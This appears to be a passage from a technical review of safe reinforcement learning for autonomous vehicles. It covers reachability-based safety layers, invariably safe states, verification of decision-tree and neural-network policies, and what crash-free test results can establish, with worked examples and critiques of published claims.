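The other remedy is to require every plan to end in a state from which the car can stay safe. In the example, the car ends its 0.8 s plan at 23.6 m/s, when the leader is travelling at 13.6 m/s. The car then needs a gap of (23.6² − 13.6²) / 16 = 23.25 m to avoid a collision. It has only 2 m, so a check of the end state rejects the plan. The plan passes only if the original gap is at least 31.25 m, so the check is as strict as the full safe-distance formula without a reaction time or margin, even though the plan covers only 0.8 s.

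A safe end state also gives the car a fallback when planning fails. The car follows its old plan to the end, then carries out the manoeuvre that made the end state safe, such as braking behind the vehicle ahead. Wang and Althoff use this approach with invariably safe sets.

### Plans that end in a stop

The simplest safe end state is a standstill, if nothing else moves. *Reachability-based Trajectory Safeguard (RTS)* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2020) ends every plan this way. The policy selects a trajectory from a simple model, and a separate controller makes the vehicle follow it. The safeguard computes the trajectory's reachable set and adds a margin for tracking error, which is how far the vehicle may stray from its planned path. If the set touches an obstacle, the safeguard draws other trajectories at random and looks for a safe one. If it finds none, the vehicle follows its previous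 plan to a stop.

Wang and Althoff correctly write that this work considers only static obstacles, but they understate its guarantee by listing it as lasting only for the planning horizon. A car that has stopped clear of all static obstacles is safe for as long as it stays there, so each plan protects it indefinitely. Kochdumper and colleagues' paper, which Wang and Althoff co-wrote, cites the same safeguard as a way to obtain a guarantee without a time limit.

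The proof relies on a tracking error that Shao and colleagues estimated by sampling, so the real error could be larger than any they observed. If the car strays further from its plan than the margin allows, it can hit an obstacle even though the plan passed the check.

Plans that end in a stop are practical mainly at low speeds. Braking at 8 m/s², a car can stop from 5 m/s in about 0.6 s but needs 3.75 s from 30 m/s. A 0.8 s plan can end in a stop only if the car starts at 6.4 m/s or less, and a 2 s plan only if it starts at 16 m/s or less. A motorway controller needs either longer plans or an end state in which the car is still moving.

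In moving traffic, the designer would also have to show that the car does not stop in another vehicle's path.

Kochdumper and colleagues compared the two approaches by flying a simulated quadrotor through 100 tunnels full of obstacles. Both had to correct the policy in 5,078 of 5,760 steps. The optimisation changed the proposed speed by 1.13 m/s on average, only about 7% less than the 1.22 m/s for random sampling. However, sampling is more likely to miss a safe action when there are many control inputs. The optimisation here used the same simple trajectory model as the sampling method, and its plans also ended in a stop, so the tunnel results do not measure the advantage of working with the full vehicle model.

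### Reachability in the sense of finding a route

Gu, Chen and colleagues (2022) use "reachability" in a different sense in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Vehicle Motion Planning with Topological Reachability Analysis*. Their program represents obstacles as shapes on a map and finds the shortest route that stays 8 m away from them. Q-learning, a basic RL algorithm, then plans the shorter sections of the route. It loses 10 points for hitting an obstacle and gains 10 for arriving in the right position. The program uses a library of curves in 40 directions to turn the result into a path the car can follow.

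The main theorem is that these curves can take the car to any target point. This is useful for route planning, but it does not rule out collisions, because "any point" includes points inside an obstacle. The theorem therefore does not support Gu and colleagues' claim that their method "can guarantee safety", or Wang and Althoff's listing of the method as having a guarantee for the planning horizon.

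The 8 m buffer provides some protection, but only while the map is accurate. In one of the paper's examples, 35% of the obstacles grow at random by 35% while the car is driving. A 30 m wide obstacle that grew by that much towards the route would extend 10.5 m and block the path. The car would then depend on what it had learned through Q-learning. The main reported result also concerns efficiency, with a distance cost 19.9% lower than a traditional planner's.

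With Gu and colleagues' planner and Wen and colleagues' controller both reclassified, 16 of the 29 works in Wang and Althoff's table have no safety guarantee. Of the four entries for the planning horizon, only Shao and colleagues' safeguard and Kochdumper and colleagues' shield still have one. The safeguard's protection lasts beyond the horizon among static obstacles, so only the shield fits the description.

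### Learned switching and risk-based reachable sets

Some researchers use reachable sets without keeping the safety proof. Miller and colleagues trained a network with PPO to decide when a backup controller should take over, aiming to avoid the needless interruptions that a recoverable set can cause. They tested the network after each training round and selected the best-performing version among those that stayed safe. The evidence for its safety is therefore empirical, although safety can be proven for the recoverable set it replaces.

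*Reachable Sets-based Trajectory Planning Combining Reinforcement Learning and iLQR* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a planner that combines reachable sets with a forecast. The planner first computes where the car can go and removes the areas with a high risk of meeting another vehicle. An RL policy proposes a trajectory, and the planner moves it into the remaining area. An optimisation method called the iterative linear quadratic regulator (iLQR) then improves the trajectory's comfort, safety and efficiency.

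The program calculates risk from a predicted path for each surrounding vehicle. It simulates the vehicle following this path with random control errors and fits a Gaussian process to the average result, which gives a probability distribution for the vehicle's position at each moment. A Gaussian distribution has no outer edge, so any boundary around the high-risk area leaves some possible positions outside it.

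The distribution can also be centred on the wrong path. If a driver is forecast to stay in lane but changes lanes, the autonomous car may plan to use the space the driver is moving into. The simulated errors are proportional to the predicted acceleration and steering, so a vehicle expected to drive straight at constant speed is given almost no error, even though its driver could brake hard. Set-based prediction would include both the lane change and the braking if they were legal.

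In simulated high-speed lane changes, the planned trajectories stayed outside the high-risk boundaries. This shows only that the planner avoided the risks it had forecast, although Huang and colleagues conclude that it ensures the vehicle's safety. A reachable set can establish where the car can go, but proving that it won't collide also requires limits that the other vehicles will not exceed. Designers could add such a proof by checking the final trajectory against a set-based prediction and requiring it to end in a safe state.

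## Guarantees with no time limit on highways and urban roads

Kochdumper and colleagues' shield protects the car for 0.8 s at a time. Predicting further ahead would not extend this protection for long, because the area that other vehicles might occupy grows too fast. Under Wang and Althoff's acceleration limit alone, a vehicle could be up to 144 m from its expected position after 5 s. Traffic rules shrink this area, but it still fills the road if the prediction is long enough. Controllers whose guarantee has no time limit therefore predict only a few seconds ahead and require each plan to end in a state from which the car can respond safely to anything lawful drivers do next.

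### States from which the car can stay safe

Pek and Althoff (2018), in *Efficient Computation of Invariably Safe States for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, defined these states and found a fast way to compute many of them. Let F_t be the set of states in which the car, at time t, touches no area that another road user might occupy. The invariably safe set is

S_t = { x ∈ F_t : from x, some control keeps the car in F_τ at every later time τ }

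The set changes over time because the traffic moves. A position 30 m behind a lorry may be safe now but unsafe in two seconds if the lorry could have braked by then.

A state is safe if the car can travel from it to another safe state without a collision. Pek and Althoff take the base case from traffic rules. If the vehicle ahead stops, the car may stop behind it and remains safe while standing there. They then work backwards in short time intervals. Any state from which the car can reach this standstill within one interval without a collision is also safe. So is any state from which it can reach one of those states in the same way, and so on.

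Computing the whole set while the car is driving takes too long, so Pek and Althoff use two smaller sets inside it. In the first, the car keeps the safe distance to the vehicle ahead, so it can avoid a collision by braking. In the second, it keeps an evasive distance, so it can swerve into a neighbouring lane that has enough room. The computing time grows only in proportion to the number of road users. The two sets leave out some safe states, such as those in which the car would have to brake and steer at the same time, which makes the car more cautious but doesn't weaken the proof.

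Suppose a car approaches a stationary obstacle at 30 m/s and can accelerate at up to 8 m/s² in any direction. It needs 56.25 m to stop. Moving 3.5 m sideways takes √(2 × 3.5 / 8) ≈ 0.94 s, in which the car covers 28 m. If the obstacle is 80 m away, the car can hold its speed for 0.8 s before it must brake if the next lane is occupied, or for 1.7 s before it must swerve if that lane is free. Pek and Althoff call this delay the time to react.

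They also allow for the limited range of the sensors by placing an imaginary stationary obstacle at the edge of the car's view. With 40 m of visibility and the same brakes, the car may drive no faster than √(2 × 8 × 40) ≈ 25 m/s. This limit protects the car from hitting a stranded vehicle beyond a bend, but the stationary obstacle does not represent a vehicle that emerges at speed from a hidden side road.

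### Keeping the last safe plan in reserve

The car also needs a fail-safe trajectory, which is a verified way to reach the safe end state. Suppose a controller plans 2 s ahead and replans every 0.4 s. It starts with a plan that avoids collisions for 2 s and ends in the invariably safe set. After 0.4 s, it looks for a new plan with the same two properties and switches if it finds one. Otherwise it continues with the old plan, which still has 1.6 s to run, and tries again 0.4 s later. If every attempt fails, the car finishes the old plan in a safe state.

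Only the first search has to succeed. This is important because the planners are cautious and often overlook safe plans.

The argument also requires other road users to stay within the predicted areas until the old plan ends. If a driver breaks a traffic rule before then, the old plan is no longer proven safe, and a new safe plan may not exist. *Enhancing motion safety by identifying safety-critical passageways* presents a way to reduce the time a car depends on other drivers to keep to the rules. It marks a Point of No Return and a Point of Guaranteed Arrival in the plan, and shortens the passageway between them before the car sets off. An overtaking car, for example, might be able to drop back until the first point and have room to return to its lane from the second. Outside the passageway, the car keeps its guarantee with no time limit.

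### Choosing among manoeuvres on the highway

In *High-level decision making for safe and reasonable autonomous lane changing*, Mirchevska, Pek and colleagues (2018) trained an agent to change lanes on simulated highways so that it stays close to a desired speed. The agent receives 13 numbers that describe its situation and learns with a deep Q-network, which estimates the future reward of each action. A mask based on the safe braking distance removes unsafe manoeuvres. The agent learned the task without causing collisions and outperformed a complex rule-based controller.

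According to Wang and Althoff, this controller's safety guarantee has no time limit. The other three controllers they list with such a guarantee are one for highways that infers its reward from examples of driving and two by Krasowski and co-authors.

The earlier of those two is from *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Lane Changing Using Set-Based Prediction* (Krasowski, Wang and Althoff, 2020). The policy observes up to six vehicles within 150 m and chooses whether to change left, change right or stay in its lane. For each manoeuvre, a planner generates many trajectories of up to 2.7 s and selects the best one that the car can physically drive. The safety layer adds full braking at the end and checks the result against a set-based prediction. The car never carries out this braking, which only serves to show that the trajectory ends in an invariably safe state. If no manoeuvre passes,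 a cruise controller with its own safety proof takes over and keeps the car in its lane.

The tests used 5.1 hours of the highD recordings, divided into scenarios of about 12.5 s. The task, as in Wang's highD tests, was to reach the final position of a recorded vehicle. Krasowski, Wang and Althoff trained an ordinary network and one with a memory of earlier observations. The table shows the results on the 20% of scenarios they kept for testing.

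| Policy | Self-caused collisions | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, no safety layer | 0.8% | 97.1% |
| Network with memory, no safety layer | 1.3% | 95.0% |
| Ordinary network, safety layer | 0.0% | 75.4% |
| Network with memory, safety layer | 0.0% | 87.5% |

The share of missed goals rose from 5.0% to 12.5% for the network with memory and from 2.9% to 24.6% for the ordinary one, so the paper's conclusion is too generous in describing the two groups' ability to reach the goal as "comparable". Some of these goals may have been impossible to reach for any car that follows the rules, because the recorded drivers sometimes violated the safe distance and their final positions could be too close to the vehicle ahead.

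The policies trained with the layer depended on it. With the layer off, they collided in 23% and 27% of the test scenarios, whereas the policies trained without it collided in about 1%. Policies trained without the layer but tested with it caused no collisions and reached 87% of their goals, as many as the best policy trained with the layer.

Training with the layer took one million steps instead of three million, but each step took 5.46 s instead of 0.112 s, so training needed about 16 times as much computing time overall. For a policy that learns in a simulator, adding the layer after training therefore gives the same result with less computing time. Training with the layer is worthwhile mainly if the car learns on real roads, where it must not crash.

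### Where the car must not stop

A car can make itself safe on a highway by braking in its lane, but this does not always work at a junction, so a safety proof for urban roads has to specify where the car may stop. Krasowski's 2024 dissertation, *Guaranteeing Complex Safety Specifications for Autonomous Vehicles via Reinforcement Learning*, reprints a 2022 paper with Zhang and Althoff that extends the lane-change method to urban junctions.

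Every 0.4 s, the urban policy normally selects a lane action (stay, change left or change right), a direction at the next junction, and one of seven accelerations from −4 to 4 m/s². It can choose any of the 63 combinations or the fail-safe manoeuvre that the layer has already verified.

The safety layer uses conflict zones, the parts of the car's lane that another vehicle's possible routes cross. For each zone, it computes the earliest time the other vehicle could arrive and treats the zone as blocked from then on. A plan consists of 0.4 s of the chosen action followed by a fail-safe manoeuvre, in which the car either brakes to a standstill or accelerates out of the junction and then brakes. The layer accepts the plan if the car is never in a zone while it is blocked and always keeps the safe distances in its lanes.

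Suppose a 4.5 m long car is travelling at 8 m/s with its front 6 m from a conflict zone 4 m wide. If it holds its speed for 0.4 s and then brakes at 8 m/s², it stops after 7.2 m, with its front 1.2 m inside the zone. If it instead brakes at 4 m/s² for the first 0.4 s and then at 8 m/s², it stops after 5.4 m, 0.6 m short of the zone. The layer can therefore verify gentle braking as safe whatever the crossing traffic does.

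The car can still hold its speed if it can get across in time. If it accelerates at 3 m/s² after the first 0.4 s, its rear leaves the zone about 1.6 s after the start of the plan. A crossing vehicle at a steady 14 m/s covers 22 m in that time, so the car can't hold its speed if such a vehicle is less than 22 m from the zone.

The tests assumed that the car could accelerate at 8 m/s² to leave the junction. At that rate, it would reach 100 km/h from a standstill in 3.5 s, which most cars cannot do. With a realistic acceleration, the car would need longer to get across, and the layer would block even more crossings.

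The layer also does not account for right of way. A driver who has stopped to let the car through could still set off at any moment, so the car must wait unless it can clear the zone before that driver can reach it. Two cars with this controller could arrive together and wait for each other indefinitely.

The researchers tested the method on about 4,800 scenarios from inD, a set of traffic recordings from Aachen in Germany. They left out pedestrians, cyclists and scenarios that did not begin in an invariably safe state. They also left out a fourth, more complex junction, where the car mostly just stopped when the layer was on. The table shows how often the car reached its goal in the test scenarios, with the rate of collisions it caused in parentheses.

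| Checks in use | Bendplatz | Frankenburg | Heckstraße |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.9% (4.1%) | 44.4% (7.2%) | 75.0% (1.4%) |
| Distances in lanes | 75.8% (1.9%) | 54.6% (4.6%) | 71.2% (2.4%) |
| Conflict zones | 43.3% (4.5%) | 30.4% (4.9%) | 51.7% (2.4%) |
| Both | 29.9% (0.0%) | 25.3% (0.0%) | 28.8% (0.0%) |

The car avoided causing any collisions only when both checks were used together, but it then missed at least 70% of its goals. Most of this drop in success came from the conflict zones. The lane check alone made the car safer and more successful at two of the three junctions. The researchers suggest that the agent learned better when it had fewer and safer actions to choose from. At Heckstraße, however, the results on the test scenarios were slightly worse with the lane check than without it.

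Krasowski attributes the low success rate mainly to the missing right-of-way rules. Adding them would shrink the areas that other vehicles might occupy, because the layer could exclude movements in which a driver fails to give way. The guarantee would then also depend on drivers following those rules. The dissertation applies this idea to ships by translating collision-avoidance rules for the open sea into temporal logic, the kind of formal language that Bouton and colleagues used for junctions, and building a learning controller that provably follows them.

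### Continuous steering and acceleration

A policy with a short list of manoeuvres relies on a separate planner for the exact path, and the list may not include the best way to drive. Wang and Althoff let the policy propose the whole motion instead. It outputs a 2 s sequence of control inputs in steps of 0.04 s, about 50 for speed and 50 for steering. The car drives the first 0.4 s of the corrected plan before it replans. The safety layer corrects each proposal in four steps:

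1. **Predict the occupied areas.** A set-based prediction covers every lawful movement of the other vehicles during the next 2 s.
2. **Compute the invariably safe set for the end of the plan.** The car must keep a safe distance to the vehicle ahead. If it has moved into a different gap, it must also keep one to the vehicle behind. While it overlaps two lanes, the conditions of both lanes apply.
3. **Extract the driving corridors.** The layer computes every position the car could reach, removes the occupied ones, and links the remaining areas from one time step to the next. A corridor is a chain of such areas that leads to the invariably safe set. Staying behind a lorry and overtaking it are two different corridors.
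4. **Find the closest safe trajectory.** The layer starts with the corridor that ends nearest to the sideways position the policy wanted.

In each corridor, it solves

minimise Σₖ ‖uₖ − u_RL,k‖²

where u_RL,k is the control input that the policy proposes for step k and uₖ is the corrected one. The trajectory must respect the vehicle's limits, stay inside the corridor and end in the invariably safe set.

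The layer solves this problem first for speed and then for steering. Splitting it keeps each part simple enough to solve quickly, but the layer can miss a safe plan because it may choose speeds that leave no safe way to steer when other speeds would have allowed one.

The solver also needs a safe set with straight edges and no inward curves. Wang and Althoff replace the curved part of its boundary with a straight line that lies inside the set. This keeps about 92% of the set's area on average and takes 2 ms, compared with 186 ms for a general method.

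Each plan must end with the car pointing along its lane and its wheels straight, because the safe-distance calculation assumes that all of the tyres' grip is available for braking. This condition prevents the conflict between braking and steering that can leave a barrier-function filter with no allowed action.

Wang and Althoff leave out the states from which the car could escape only by swerving. They found that the evasive set was somewhat smaller on average than the safe-distance set, and computing it requires a longer prediction. But the sizes of the two sets do not show how many states belong only to the evasive set. Pek and Althoff note that at higher speeds, the distance needed to swerve is usually shorter than the distance needed to brake. In the example at 30 m/s, it was half as long.

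The layer also requires a large following distance, because the whole 2 s proposal has to be safe. Suppose the car and its leader are both travelling at 25 m/s and can brake at 8 m/s², and the car's reaction time is 0.3 s. The policy proposes holding the speed for 2 s. By then, the leader could have braked to 9 m/s and covered only 34 m, while the car has covered 50 m. The car would then need a gap of 41.5 m, so it must start at least 57.5 m behind the leader. A plan that holds the speed for 0.4 s and then brakes fully, which is the type the urban controller checks, needs a starting gap of only about 14 m. Wang and Althoff's layer may therefore begin to slow the car well before braking is necessary.

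### Results on German motorways

Wang and Althoff converted the highD recordings into 2,816 scenarios of 40 s each. They first drove the car with random actions to find out which scenarios the layer could handle.

| Outcome with random actions | Share of scenarios |
|---|---|
| No safe longitudinal plan at the start | 16.48% |
| No safe lateral plan at the start | 1.13% |
| Collision attributed to another vehicle | 11.51% |
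| Goal reached | 23.79% |
| Time ran out | 47.09% |

The researchers then trained an agent on 70% of the 2,352 scenarios that had a safe longitudinal plan. It never caused a collision or left the road during training, and it learned much faster than the agent without the layer.

The faster learning is less certain than the safety result. Wang and Althoff measure it in training steps, which leaves out the layer's computing time. They also do not say whether the unprotected agent trained on the same reduced set of scenarios. If it also trained on the difficult starts, the scenarios may explain part of the difference in learning speed.

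The layer found no safe plan for 16.48% of the starting states, which came from real drivers, so the guarantee would be unavailable in those cases. Wang and Althoff do not explain why, but short following distances are a likely cause, since the drivers in the lane-change study often kept less than the safe distance. An automated car could begin its journey parked, in a safe state, but any driver who cut in closely could put it in a state without a safe plan. The car would then depend on its previous plan and, after that, on a simple emergency planner with no safety proof.

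The guarantee also assumes very good brakes. The layer sets the maximum acceleration of every vehicle, including the car it controls, at 11.5 m/s², which Krasowski, Wang and Althoff based on mid-sized cars such as the BMW 320i. At 30 m/s, a car braking at this rate stops in about 39 m. If a wet road or worn tyres limit the car to 8 m/s² while the leader still brakes at 11.5 m/s², the car needs 17 m more to stop than the layer calculated.

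Wang and Althoff write that engineers should first check the simplified model against data from the real vehicle. They tested the safety layer only in simulation, although an earlier planner had used their more detailed vehicle model in real test drives.

### Collisions attributed to others

The 11.51% corresponds to 324 collisions. The scenarios with a safe start contain at most 26 hours of driving, so another vehicle hit the car at least once every five minutes on average. This rate would be unacceptable on a real road, regardless of who was at fault.

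Much of it probably comes from the test method. Suppose the car and a recorded vehicle 20 m behind it are both travelling at 30 m/s. If the car brakes at 4 m/s², the recorded vehicle keeps following its original path and hits the car after 3.2 s. A real driver who reacted after 1 s and braked at 6 m/s² would come only 6 m closer before the speeds matched. The random actions make the problem worse because they produce more unexpected manoeuvres than a trained policy would.

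Recorded traffic can also hide dangers because recorded vehicles don't react to the car. A real driver surprised by the car might swerve and force a third vehicle into the car's path.

How a study assigns blame also affects its result. In the urban study, a vehicle that hits the car from behind is at fault because it violated the safe distance. The safety layer enforces much the same rules that the study uses to assign blame, so a car that always obeys them can hardly be at fault, however often other vehicles hit it. If the car causes no collisions, that is good evidence that the software applies the rules correctly, but weak evidence that the car would seldom crash. In their survey, Krasowski and colleagues describe legal safety as a weakened requirement.

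Wang and Althoff report the collisions in which other vehicles hit the autonomous car, but the 2020 lane-change study excluded the scenarios in which these occurred, so its results do not show how often they happen. A more informative test would use traffic that reacts to the car and count all collisions before sorting them by cause.

### Whether the layer runs in real time

Wang and Althoff state in their abstract that the method provides safety guarantees in real time. As tested, however, the safety layer took 473 ms on average, which is longer than the 400 ms the car has between replans. A simulator can pause until the layer finishes, but a real car at 30 m/s travels 14 m in 473 ms.

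If a new plan is late, the car can stay safe by following the old one. If the layer also reserved a fixed computing time, as Kochdumper and colleagues suggest for their shield, the car could replan every 0.6 s, for example, and keep its guarantee. But it would respond more slowly to the policy and to changes in traffic.

Wang and Althoff reply that their software is a prototype and would run faster if they removed its Python interfaces and did all the computations in C++. This is plausible, because the time would have to fall by only about 15% to reach 400 ms. Halving the time for the set-based prediction alone would reduce the average to 381 ms.

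Even an average below 400 ms would not be enough to support the real-time claim, because some computations take longer than the average and the prediction slows down as the number of road users grows. The sensors and the software that interprets them also need part of each cycle. Wang and Althoff measured average times on a server processor. They would need to measure the longest computing time in dense traffic, on a computer that fits in a car.

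## Proofs about the trained policy itself

A safety layer uses computing time in every planning cycle. Engineers can avoid this by proving, before the car drives, that the trained policy never leads it into an unsafe state. If the proof succeeds, the policy can drive without the layer.

The proof has to cover the policy, the vehicle and its surroundings together, because whether an action is safe depends on the situation. Position and speed are continuous, so a verification program can't check every state. It has to work with whole regions of states, which is hard when the policy is a neural network with thousands of weights. Researchers have either replaced the network with something simpler or kept it small.

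### Replacing the network with a decision tree

In *Can you trust your autonomous car?* (2021), Schmidt, Kontes and colleagues train a neural network with RL and a required safety distance, then extract a decision tree that imitates the network. *Safe and Reliable AI for Autonomous Systems* (Plinge, Kontes and colleagues, 2024), a chapter of *Unlocking Artificial Intelligence* (Mutschler, Münzenmayer and colleagues, 2024), describes the method in more detail.

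A decision tree selects an action through a series of yes-or-no questions. The tree in the chapter has 27 questions and 28 endings, and uses only five numbers: the car's own speed, and the distance and relative speed of two other vehicles. Each ending is one of five actions (brake, hold speed, accelerate, change left or change right). In one branch, where both other vehicles are slower than the car or only slightly faster, the car accelerates if the farther vehicle is behind it and changes to the left lane if that vehicle is ahead.

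The extraction adapts VIPER, a method by Bastani and colleagues (2018). The current tree drives in the simulator, and the program stores any drive that violates a safety constraint in a set of critical cases. The next tree trains on this set and on a sample of all recorded driving, so its training data includes many dangerous situations. A tree becomes a candidate only if it passes a test without violations. After a fixed number of rounds, the program selects the candidate with the highest reward, which includes a large penalty for violations. This selection may explain why Schmidt and colleagues found the tree safer than the network trained for safety.

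*Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* (2023) trains small decision trees directly with RL, without an imitation step, and allows continuous actions. In driving tasks, these trees matched other methods or outperformed them by up to 33%.

### Searching for a crash with a solver

To verify the tree, the researchers write three sets of logical conditions. S describes how the vehicles move, P describes the tree's decisions, and C describes a crash. They want to prove

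S ∧ P ⇒ ¬C

which means that no crash can occur if the vehicles move as S describes and the car follows the tree. A program called Z3 searches for numbers that satisfy S, P and C all at once. If no such numbers exist, the model rules out a crash.

Suppose a car approaches a stopped obstacle at up to 30 m/s, starting 100 to 200 m away. Its policy checks the gap every 0.1 s. If the gap is 60 m or less, the car brakes at 8 m/s², and otherwise it holds its speed. In the worst case, the car is moving at 30 m/s and the gap is just over 60 m at one check, so it starts braking just over 57 m from the obstacle. It needs 56.25 m to stop, so the solver finds no crash.

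If the designer changes the limit to 59 m, the solver finds a counterexample. A car 59.1 m away and travelling at 30 m/s holds its speed for another step and is then 56.1 m away, 15 cm too close to stop. This failure happens only at speeds above about 29.9 m/s, so random test drives could easily miss it.

The car in this example stops after a limited number of steps, but traffic continues indefinitely. *Safety Verification of Decision-Tree Policies in Continuous Time* (Schilling, Lukina and colleagues, 2023) proves that no algorithm can decide the safety of every system controlled by a decision tree, even with the simplest dynamics. The problem is solvable over a finite horizon, but solving it can still take very long. Plinge and colleagues do not state how many steps their formula covers.

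### What the linear model leaves out

Schmidt and colleagues claim their proof only for linearized system dynamics, in which linear equations replace the real ones. The linear equations are exact in the example, because each action sets a fixed acceleration for a fixed time, which makes the next gap and speed linear functions of the current ones. But steering, tyre forces and the relation between speed and stopping distance are nonlinear.

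An engineer might approximate the stopping distance v²/16 by its tangent at 25 m/s. At 35 m/s, the tangent gives 70.3 m, but the car needs 76.6 m. The tangent is never above the true curve, so every error makes the car look safer than it is, and a proof for the linear model alone does not carry over to the real car. Kochdumper and colleagues' shield accounts for this by treating the largest approximation error as an extra disturbance.

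Other drivers are also hard to describe with linear equations. In the simulator, they follow the intelligent driver model, a standard nonlinear formula for car following. Wang and Althoff note that the method does not explicitly predict other traffic, so the proof covers other drivers only as far as S describes them.

Wang and Althoff list the proof as covering motorways, roundabouts and intersections. Plinge and colleagues write that the approach extends to roundabouts and intersections, but their example of verification is a lane change, and they test the trees only on overtaking. The evidence is therefore strongest for motorways.

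### Overtaking two cars

In the test, the learning car approaches two slower cars in the right lane of a two-lane motorway. The rear one is faster than the front one and may pull out to overtake it just as the learning car tries to pass both. Each drive starts with random distances and speeds and lasts up to 40 steps.

Training for safety greatly reduced crashes and shortened the distance covered by less than 10%. The improvement was larger when the other cars changed speed at random. In individual training runs, the policy had no crashes in either kind of traffic.

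Plinge and colleagues conclude that their policies achieve perfect safety in their training environment. Their test supports this only weakly, because they evaluated each policy for just 20,000 steps, or about 500 full drives. A policy that crashes in one drive out of 500 on average would still have a 37% chance of completing that test without a crash.

### Seven seconds of a racing car

Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019), in *Case Study*, verified neural networks directly. The networks steered an F1/10 model racing car, the type Kochdumper and colleagues also used, through hallways with right-angle turns. The car ran at constant throttle, with a top speed of about 2.4 m/s. Its only sensor was a LiDAR scanner, which measures the distance to the nearest surface along each of many laser rays.

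The property to be proved was that the car stays more than 0.3 m from the walls for 7 s, starting from anywhere in a 20 cm wide range in the middle of the hallway. That was long enough for the car to take one turn and drive about halfway down the next hallway. With ten measurements a second, the proof had to cover about 70 steering decisions.

It also needed a model of the sensor. For a ray that meets a wall at an angle φ from the perpendicular, the measured distance is

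y = d / cos φ

where d is the car's distance from the wall. The program must also work out which of up to four walls each ray hits. If the car's position is uncertain, a ray near a corner might hit either of two walls, and the proof has to follow both possibilities.

Rays almost parallel to a wall cause a further problem, because they can turn a small uncertainty in the car's heading into a large uncertainty in the network's input. If the wall is 0.75 m away, turning the car by 1° changes the length of a ray 10° from the perpendicular by about 2 mm, but one at 75° by 20 cm.

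The researchers used Verisig, which converts the network into equations that a reachability program can process together with the car and LiDAR models. To keep the reachable sets small, they divided the starting range into strips 0.5 cm wide, or narrower if the proof failed. They trained twelve networks that took 21 LiDAR rays as input and had two layers of 64 or 128 neurons, and they verified seven of them.

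For these seven networks, each strip took 1 to 2.4 hours on average. A complete proof covered 40 or 100 strips and needed roughly 42 to 115 hours of computing, though the strips could be processed in parallel.

With 41 rays, a smaller network passed on 98 of 100 strips, but the checks on the other two had not finished after 24 hours, so the proof did not cover the whole starting range. No network with 61 rays passed, and a full scan has 1,081. The network accounted for only about 10% of the computing time, and the models of the car and its sensor took up most of the rest.

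### Verified controllers in a real hallway

Ivanov and colleagues then drove the real car in a hallway with the same dimensions. Some surfaces reflected the laser so that the scanner registered open space where there was a wall. They tested every 21-ray network ten times with most of these surfaces covered and ten times with them uncovered. The table groups the networks by size and training algorithm (DDPG or TD3). A run counts as safe if the car hit no wall.

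| Networks | Verified | Safe runs, covered | Safe runs, uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG, 64 neurons per layer | 2 of 3 | 28 of 30 | 10 of 30 |
| DDPG, 128 neurons per layer | 0 of 3 | 26 of 30 | 12 of 30 |
| TD3, 64 neurons per layer | 3 of 3 | 28 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| TD3, 128 neurons per layer | 2 of 3 | 27 of 30 | 27 of 30 |

With the surfaces uncovered, one verified network had no safe runs and another had only two. The proofs were valid, but they assumed that every ray returns the true distance to a wall.

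In the covered hallway, the seven verified networks were safe in 64 of 70 runs (91%) and the five unverified ones in 45 of 50 (90%). These counts do not support the researchers' claim that verification there "is strongly correlated with safe performance". The training algorithm made a much larger difference once the surfaces were uncovered, when 90% of runs were safe with TD3 and 37% with DDPG.

Ivanov and colleagues reproduced the failures in simulation by removing five rays near the turn, but could not train a network that handled the missing rays. *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* (2023) studies the same car and includes reflected rays in the sensor model as adversarial noise.

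The guarantee also ends after 7 s. To extend it to further turns, the researchers would have to show that the car leaves each turn in a state from which the next turn is also safe. They suggest using the repeated structure of the hallways to do this.

### Networks checked for unlimited time

Prebet and colleagues' proof for two cars in one lane already shows which actions keep the ego car safe for unlimited time. Instead of following a whole drive, they only have to check that the network selects such an action in every state from which a crash is still avoidable. In these states, braking behind another car is always safe, but holding speed or accelerating is safe only if the gap is long enough. If the network selects a safe action in every such state, the guarantee covers a drive of any length.

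In 3.6 hours, a tool called NCubeV found almost 15,000 regions of states in which the first network selected an unsafe action. Starting from examples in these regions, the researchers produced 538 crashes in the simulator's normal traffic. The ego car could have avoided all of these crashes by braking.

They then trained a smaller network, with two layers of 16 neurons, because computing time grows exponentially with network size. During training, other cars often made emergency stops. In 1,000 test drives behind a braking car, this network never crashed. But verification, which took 1.9 hours, found 11,059 unsafe regions, and simulations started from these regions produced thousands of crashes.

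This check covered scenes with two to five cars. It assumed that each additional car was slower than the one ahead of it, which rules out a line of cars closing in on a traffic jam. The researchers did not obtain a certified driving network, even with this assumption and only 32 neurons in the network's two layers.

### Certifying a policy or adding a layer

A proof about the finished policy gives no protection during training, when the agent crashes most often. Engineers also have to verify the policy again if they retrain it even slightly, whereas the proof for a safety layer remains valid.

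Some researchers verify the policy repeatedly during training. Yang, Zheng and Chen (2024) write in *Verification and Interpretation-Driven Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework* that earlier methods of this kind train inefficiently and are hard to deploy. Their system, Reintrainer, combines verification with an interpretation of the network in each round of training.

Camera input would make verification much harder. Even a 64 × 64-pixel greyscale image gives the network 4,096 inputs, about 100 times as many as the 41-ray scan. Image networks usually have convolutional layers, which the tools available at the time of Ivanov and colleagues' study had to expand into much larger ordinary layers. The proof would also need a model of how the road looks in different light and weather, and no formula for that is as simple as the one for a laser ray.

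If the proof succeeds, the car can use the policy exactly as trained, without a run-time checker or fallback controller. A decision tree also takes almost no time to evaluate. A failed proof is still useful because it gives the engineers specific situations to correct. They can also use the same safety condition in a shield, as Prebet and colleagues did with their first network.

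## What crash-free tests show and what proofs leave to be tested

Many learned controllers, including some without a safety proof, finish their tests without a crash. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of drives.

### What zero crashes can rule out

Suppose a controller crashes with probability p in each drive, and the drives are independent. Its chance of completing N drives without a crash is (1 − p)ᴺ. The largest crash rate that still gives this result a 5% chance comes from

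(1 − p)ᴺ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/N

After N crash-free drives, the 95% upper limit on the crash rate is about 3/N. Kochdumper and colleagues ran 2,000 scenarios with their shield without a crash, so the limit is 0.15%, or one crash in 667 drives.

The same policy crashed ten times in these scenarios without the shield. If the shield had no effect, each of the ten crashes would have been equally likely to happen with or without it. The chance that all ten would happen under the same condition is 2 × 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.002, so the test is strong evidence that the shield prevents crashes, but not that the crash rate with the shield is zero.

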